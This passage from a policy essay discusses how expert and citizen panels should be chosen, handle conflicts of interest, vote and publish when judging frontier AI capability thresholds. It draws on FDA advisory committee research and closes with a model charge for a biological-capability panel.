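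NICE eventually replaced the council with a programme called NICE Listens, which recruits people for particular projects. This avoids one drawback of a standing council, whose members gradually become insiders. But each new group has to learn the subject from the beginning, and the organisers have more control over what it hears.

A citizens' forum on AI could also discuss principles, such as whether one attack that kills 10,000 people is worse than 100 attacks that kill 100 each, or how much risk its members would accept for faster medical research. A regulator could then draw on the members' reasoning when choosing a number, and the members would not need to understand laboratory protocols.

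Some experts in the 2024 survey doubted that the public knows enough to contribute much. That is a fair objection to asking citizens whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker one to asking them what they value. The small size of citizen groups is a more serious problem. If 60% of the population holds a view, there is about a 10% chance that most members of a random group of 30 will hold the opposite view, and about an 8% chance of a tie. Organisers should therefore run several groups and pay more attention to the reasons members give than to how they vote.

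No government appears to have convened such a forum in 2025 or 2026 to ask how much risk from frontier AI people would accept. The OECD ran an open consultation alongside the expert survey in 2024, but only 45 people took part. They included Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who had published on thresholds, and at least three participants had also answered the expert survey. An open invitation mostly attracts people with a professional interest, which is why NICE selected its council members instead.

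### When nobody else has chosen

An expert panel has the weakest claim to set the limit, but if no public body has set one and the panel doesn't propose one, the developer's limit stays in force. The reactor committee's approach is a reasonable compromise. A panel can publish provisional numerical limits, label them as value judgements, show how each would affect models already in use, and ask a named public authority to adopt, change or reject them.

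A panel's provisional limit could become permanent because nobody wants to reopen the question. An expiry date would help. If the limit lapsed after 12 months, officials would have to endorse it, replace it or publicly admit that they had no limit.

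## How should a panel be chosen, vote and publish?

Even a panel with a narrow written remit can drift outside it. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee whether there was "substantial evidence" that deramiocel, a cell therapy, works against heart muscle disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The committee voted no, 9 to 3. According to BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor's DMD therapy*, Cynthia Tifft sympathised with the families but voted no "given the question that was asked". Debra Dunn, a patient advocate, was not fully convinced by the evidence but voted yes, partly because patients "don't have an alternative". The lack of an alternative may be a good reason to approve a drug, but it isn't evidence that the drug works. The 9 to 3 count mixes Dunn's answer with those of members who kept to the question.

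### Specialists and affected groups

The FDA seats specialists and lay members on the same drug committees. The law requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. Lay members can correct an assumption that no specialist would think to question. But when everyone votes on one question, nobody can tell afterwards how much the result depended on the evidence.

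For a capability threshold, two linked panels would probably work better than one. Ethicists, lawyers and people from affected groups would advise a public authority on how much risk to accept, before any particular model is in dispute. Specialists would then estimate what a model can do. The first panel could question the specialists' assumptions while the tests can still be changed, and the specialists could explain what each level of risk tolerance would mean in practice. The EU already has two such bodies but has not divided the questions between them this way.

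A single mixed panel works better when the criteria leave little room for value judgments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a panel with members from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. It would judge whether AI companies have properly answered questions about who can stop their work. Each answer must include a named person, a date and a number. It must also identify a stop that someone has used or independently tested, or admit that neither has happened. An investor and a doctor can check an answer against these requirements even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

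Giving affected groups seats on a panel does not guarantee its independence from industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the group received money from the company whose drug was under review. They did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote, but an AI panel that reserved a seat for users or patients would need to ask who funds the representative's organisation.

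### Conflicts of interest and votes

The best evidence on financial ties and voting also comes from FDA drug committees. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared the financial interests of 1,379 members with their votes on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. An older study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, which was possible at only 23 of them. In the table, the sponsor is the company whose drug is under review.

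| Study period | Members' ties | Support for the drug, relative to members without that tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2011 | Only to the sponsor | Odds 1.49 times as high (p = 0.03) |
| 1997–2011 | To the sponsor and its competitors | Odds 1.16 times as high (p = 0.48) |
| 1997–2011 | On advisory boards for the sponsor only | Odds 4.97 times as high (p = 0.005) |
| 2001–2004 | To the sponsor | 0.74 times as likely (95% interval 0.39 to 1.39) |
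| 2001–2004 | To a competitor | 1.20 times as likely (1.12 to 1.28) |
| 2001–2004 | To either | 1.10 times as likely (1.03 to 1.17) |

Suppose members without ties favour the sponsor half the time. Members with ties only to the sponsor, whose odds of favouring it are 1.49 times as high, then do so about 60% of the time, and members of its advisory boards do so about 83% of the time. If three members of an 11-member panel sit on the sponsor's advisory board and everyone votes independently, the chance of a majority for the sponsor is 74%, compared with 50% if no member has ties. If the three instead have the average kind of tie to the sponsor alone, the chance is 57%.

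The older study's figure of 0.74 for ties to the sponsor doesn't contradict this. It comes from only 11 meetings, and its interval easily includes 1.2, the ratio for a rise from 50% to 60%.

In the older study, excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that also found little effect on outcomes. One exception was a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Ties therefore matter most in close votes.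 Easy cases don't need a panel, so an AI panel is likely to see many close ones.

None of these studies can show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. Either way, a member who favours the sponsor makes a favourable majority more likely, so whoever appoints the panel has less reason to care which explanation is right.

### The shortage of independent experts in AI

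Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for developers or used to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that many experts also hold equity in these companies. It recommends that an audit's leader hold none in the company under review and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. It also warns that income limits of 10% or 15% may be too strict for auditors in such a small industry.

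Disclosure of industry ties is the minimum, and sometimes even that is missing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that five of an earlier AI policy paper's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. Governments don't always seek independent advisers either. The first 13 members of President Trump's science council included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia but only one academic, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Trump has asked this council for a report on AI risks.

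*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes stricter rules for a confidential panel of five to seven reviewers. Anyone who had taken money from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months could not serve as an academic member. Any member who had written a paper with the people under review in the past five years would have to step aside from that case. Papers in this field often have dozens of authors, so the second rule could exclude a large share of the specialists.

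The FDA's experience suggests that strict conflict-of-interest rules need not exclude many experts. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers 17 meetings on opioid drugs between 2018 and 2025. Out of 496 invitations, only 15 led to a recusal and one to a waiver for a financial conflict. But the FDA can draw on every medical school in the country. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who thinks an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team. It would be hard to find all those people outside the industry.

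A panel can let insiders present evidence and answer questions without giving them a vote, and have them leave before the members make their estimates. RAND tried something similar with *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which was written by people with financial or institutional interests in the subject. The peer reviewers received a full account of those interests and had to consider whether the methods or recommendations favoured them.

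It would be risky to conclude from the drug studies that experts with ties to several AI companies are safe to appoint. A strict finding about one developer's model sets a precedent for its rivals' models, so the whole industry may prefer leniency. Even on the drug committees, members with ties to a competitor were somewhat more likely to favour the drug.

Whoever appoints the panel can cause the same problem without paying anyone. In 2025 the FDA replaced some of its committees with panels of scientists who shared the commissioner's views, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. RAPS reports that two legal and medical researchers have questioned whether this was lawful. *Who Can Say No?* judges a member's independence only by who can remove them and who pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord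 signed by AI developers doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts, though her firm sells the kind of assessment she recommends.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. Earlier studies found disagreement in 22% and 28% of cases.

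One year after advisory committees voted on new drugs, the FDA had approved 85% of those that received a favourable vote and had not approved 88% of those that received an unfavourable one. The eventual figures were 97% and 67%, but these overstate how readily the agency overrules an unfavourable vote, because many later approvals followed new evidence that the agency usually did not ask the committee to review. AI developers also change their models and safeguards after a review, so a panel's finding should lapse when the system changes enough to affect it.

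An agency's agreement with its advisory committee is only weak evidence that the committee influenced it. Daval and colleagues suggest that committees may persuade the agency, correctly predict what it was going to do, or consist of people the agency chose to get the answer it wanted.

The FDA disagreed with its committees on three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The increase could be chance, since three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the time if the underlying rate were still 16%. The drop in meetings is harder to explain by chance. KFF Health News counted seven meetings between the change of president and September 2025, compared with 22 in the same part of the previous year.

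### Whether committees should vote

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, wanted "more Advisory Committees but less voting", AgencyIQ reports. He thought people got too worked up about votes, when the agency needed the reasons behind them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes his complaint about "gladiator votes" and argues for keeping votes or holding more of them. CSPI (2024), another consumer group, says that a vote makes members face the same choice as the agency and helps hold the agency to account. Members can still explain their votes.

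In a survey of 400 current and former FDA advisory committee members, 95% wanted the committees to keep voting, according to BioPharma Dive. A consultancy whose clients appear before the committees ran the survey. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 87% of 30 members gave voting the highest rating for importance. These surveys show that members value voting, but they are weak evidence that votes improve decisions, because people rarely want to give up influence.

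CSPI's argument is strongest for a panel with a wide remit, because members who are supposed to recommend a decision should have to face the same choice as the decision-maker. A panel with a technical remit should not make that choice, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. Such a panel can still be accountable by publishing numerical estimates that outsiders can compare with later evidence.

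### When majorities contradict themselves

Voting on facts and values separately can create a new problem, though it seems to solve the original one. Suppose a panel of three is considering whether to restrict a model. Each member thinks a restriction is justified only if both the model gives attackers a fivefold uplift and that much uplift is too risky.

| Member | Does the model give a fivefold uplift? | Is a fivefold uplift too risky? | Restrict the model? |
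|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members accept each claim, but two of the three also reject the restriction that follows from them. The panel's collective view is therefore inconsistent even though each member's own view is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can accept every consistent set of opinions, give all members equal weight, treat each claim in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent collective view.

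The chair of such a panel can decide the outcome by choosing what its members vote on. A vote on the two claims leads to a restriction, while a vote on the restriction defeats it by 2 to 1. The second vote also doesn't show why the restriction failed. A better experiment might change Cara's mind but wouldn't change Ben's, because he already accepts the uplift and is willing to tolerate it.

The problem disappears if the panel answers only the first question and a public authority answers the second. If the authority has decided that a fivefold uplift is too risky, the panel's 2 to 1 finding on uplift leads to a restriction. If the authority tolerates a fivefold uplift, there is no restriction, even though Ana and Cara both think it is too risky. Their views on acceptable risk could still reach the authority through the other panel or a public consultation.

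Majority votes on purely factual questions can also contradict each other. On a three-member panel, two members might think that a model gives attackers a large uplift and two might think that attackers can get access to it, while only one believes both. A majority would then accept each claim separately but reject the two combined. Members should therefore also estimate the probability of the whole claim that the decision depends on. Averaging their probabilities avoids the contradiction, because the average of consistent sets of probabilities is always consistent.

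A panel that does advise on acceptable risk should finish its factual estimates first and publish them separately. If it then votes on a recommendation, each member should say whether new evidence could change their vote.

### Dissent and secrecy

Forcing a consensus can produce a number that nobody believes. If seven members put a model's uplift at 1.5 and two put it at six, the average is 2.5. With a twofold threshold, the panel would appear to have found that the model crossed it, though seven of the nine members think it hasn't. The report should print all nine estimates and explain why the two groups disagree. The two may have seen a way of prompting the model that the others haven't, in which case the next step is to test it.

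Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the UN panel acknowledged disagreement only by saying that "no member endorses every point". The panel named its funders but gave no amounts, and it published no declarations of members' interests. Readers therefore can't tell which points members disputed or whether anyone taking a side had a stake in them. In the International AI Safety Report's first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe their advisers' role more clearly, stating that the expert panel "provided technical feedback only".

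Some evidence has to stay secret. A report that explained exactly which laboratory steps a model can teach would help the people it is meant to stop, and developers have legitimate trade secrets. The NeurIPS reproducibility proposal would give reviewers confidential access and require a public statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence is adequate, signed by role rather than by name. That protects reviewers from pressure but makes it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest. A better compromise is to publish the members' names and interests, publish their estimates without attribution, and let members dissent under their own names.

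Publishing the probability, the range and the main reasons will seldom be hazardous, so they should be public even when the evidence is not. Someone other than the developer should decide what to remove, and the report should show where anything has been removed, as the better agreements for embedded assessors already allow. Publication should also be automatic. If a panel normally publishes within two weeks, everyone can see when a report is missing. The Associated Press reports that the US government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its findings, and that Congress asked why in August.

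Timing matters as well as openness. In 2025 an FDA official argued that committee meetings on individual drugs had become redundant because the agency now publishes its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, who heads CSPI, told KFF Health News that the two are not equivalent. Outsiders can comment at a meeting before the agency decides, but a letter only explains the decision afterward.

### Powers

A panel's power should depend on how much of the decision consists of value judgements. The table compares four arrangements.

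| Power | Main weakness | With a technical remit | With a wider remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The decision-maker can avoid bad news by not asking | Enough for routine tests | Too weak, since the awkward questions may never arise |
| Advice on the panel's own initiative | False alarms use up time and goodwill | Suitable for warnings about dangers nobody listed | Suitable if the panel labels its opinions |
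| Duty to comply or explain | The explanation may be empty unless someone can challenge it | Suitable, if rejecting a finding requires a scientific reason | Best fit, because the decision-maker keeps the final choice |
| Binding ceiling | Experts can move the limit through technical assumptions | Suitable only after a public body has chosen the tolerance | Unsuitable, because experts would decide for everyone |

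The FDA's advisory committees usually give advice only when the agency asks for it, which is a weakness because the agency can choose not to ask. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues also mention that the agency's vaccine committee once declined to endorse a third dose of a COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the agency authorised it without consulting the committee again. The committee could have responded if it had had the power to start its own inquiry.

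A duty to comply or explain suits most AI panels because it works whether they give estimates or recommendations. A regulator that rejects an estimate of uplift should say what is wrong with the evidence. If it accepts the estimate but rejects a recommendation, it can say that it values the benefits more, and voters can judge that. A company that rejects its panel's advice must explain why publicly, because otherwise it will be explaining itself only to people it chose.

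The Pacific fishery council's ceiling is binding but preserves the division of labour, since officials choose the tolerance and scientists estimate the uncertainty. A similar rule for AI could automatically require stronger safeguards when the panel's probability estimate exceeds the regulator's tolerance. But it would put more pressure on the experts, because a developer could change the legal result by winning an argument about a technical assumption. Comply or explain is probably safer for the first few years, until the panel has some record of how reliable its estimates are.

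### Decisions in days

A standing panel can meet quickly only if the slow administrative work is already done. The FDA must publish any waiver for a financial conflict at least 15 days before a meeting, which is a long wait in a case like Astra's. An AI panel should check its members every year for conflicts of interest involving any major developer, so that when a case arrives it only has to ask what has changed.

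A standing panel won't have every kind of specialist, so it also needs a list of temporary members. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, about half of the members who took part in 88 FDA meetings were temporary. The agency's actions matched the temporary members' majority 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7% of the time, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Recruiting temporary members at the last minute is risky. BioSpace quotes an anonymous insider who said that a 2025 meeting on cancer drugs fell into "absolute chaos", partly because a hiring freeze had kept out temporary members with the right expertise.

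The panel should also approve the main tests before a developer runs them. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* describes an April 2026 meeting where a committee voted 6 to 3 against a breast cancer drug. The members kept returning to the lack of evidence that patients lived longer, although the trial was too small to show this. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, thought that discussing the trial's design would have been more useful. Members of an AI panel who think that novices need 40 hours of practice with a model should say so before the trial begins, when the developer can still provide that time.

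General advice of this kind cannot replace reviews of individual models, although some FDA leaders hoped it could replace reviews of individual drugs. A regulator that received only general advice could apply it to a particular case however it liked, without an independent check. Thresholds agreed in advance also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mechanisms for changing both the thresholds' values and what they measure. A yearly review would work, as long as no one can use it to change a threshold while a model is waiting for a decision.

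In an emergency, five of nine members might give a first estimate within a week, and the full panel would confirm or correct it later. The developer could use the first estimate to add safeguards, but not to remove them.

### A model charge

This charge is for a standing panel that advises a public regulator on whether a model has crossed a biological-capability threshold. Most of the evidence behind it comes from other fields, its numbers are illustrative, and its provisions have not been tested together.

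| Charge to the panel | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the probability that the model at least doubles novices' success at the listed laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. Do the same for a tenfold increase. | Members would each read a word such as "significant" according to their own values. The second figure shows the chance of a much worse case. |
| 2. Do not say whether the risk is acceptable. The regulator has recorded its tolerance and will reveal it after you report. | If one body answers each question, the panel's majorities on facts and values cannot contradict each other. Members also can't aim their estimates at a known limit. |
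| 3. Nine specialists will make the estimates. A separate panel of ethicists, lawyers and affected groups will advise on tolerance and may question your assumptions. | In the deramiocel vote, one count mixed judgements of the evidence with sympathy for patients. |
| 4. An appointments body independent of developers will choose and pay you for a fixed term. Nobody may remove you because of a finding. | The FDA's hand-picked panels show how appointments can settle the answer in advance. |
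| 5. Do not take part if you have held shares in the developer, advised it or taken its money in the past 24 months. Publish all other ties to the industry. | Drug advisers who served only on the sponsor's boards had about five times the odds of favouring it. The 24 months is a convention, not a research finding. |
| 6. Hear from the developer's staff and other experts with conflicts, but make your estimates without them. | Much of the knowledge is inside the companies, and a witness has less influence on the result than a voting member. |
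| 7. Estimate privately, discuss, then estimate again. Print every estimate, the plain average and the assumptions that could change the result. Any member may publish a dissent. | Second-round estimates were more accurate in the Great Barrier Reef test, and a consensus figure can be one that no member believes. |
| 8. Publish within 14 days. An independent officer may remove hazardous details and trade secrets but must mark each gap. The regulator receives everything. | Readers can then see how far the secrecy limits what they can check, and a missing report is obvious. |
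| 9. If three members suspect a serious danger outside these questions, warn the regulator without waiting for a request. | A panel that can speak only when asked depends on the decision-maker's willingness to hear bad news. |
| 10. Give a first estimate within seven days. The regulator must then act on your findings or publicly explain why not, and the developer may not release the model until it has. | Frontier cases can develop within weeks. The ozone cases suggest that a duty to explain has most force when a panel clearly labels its findings. |
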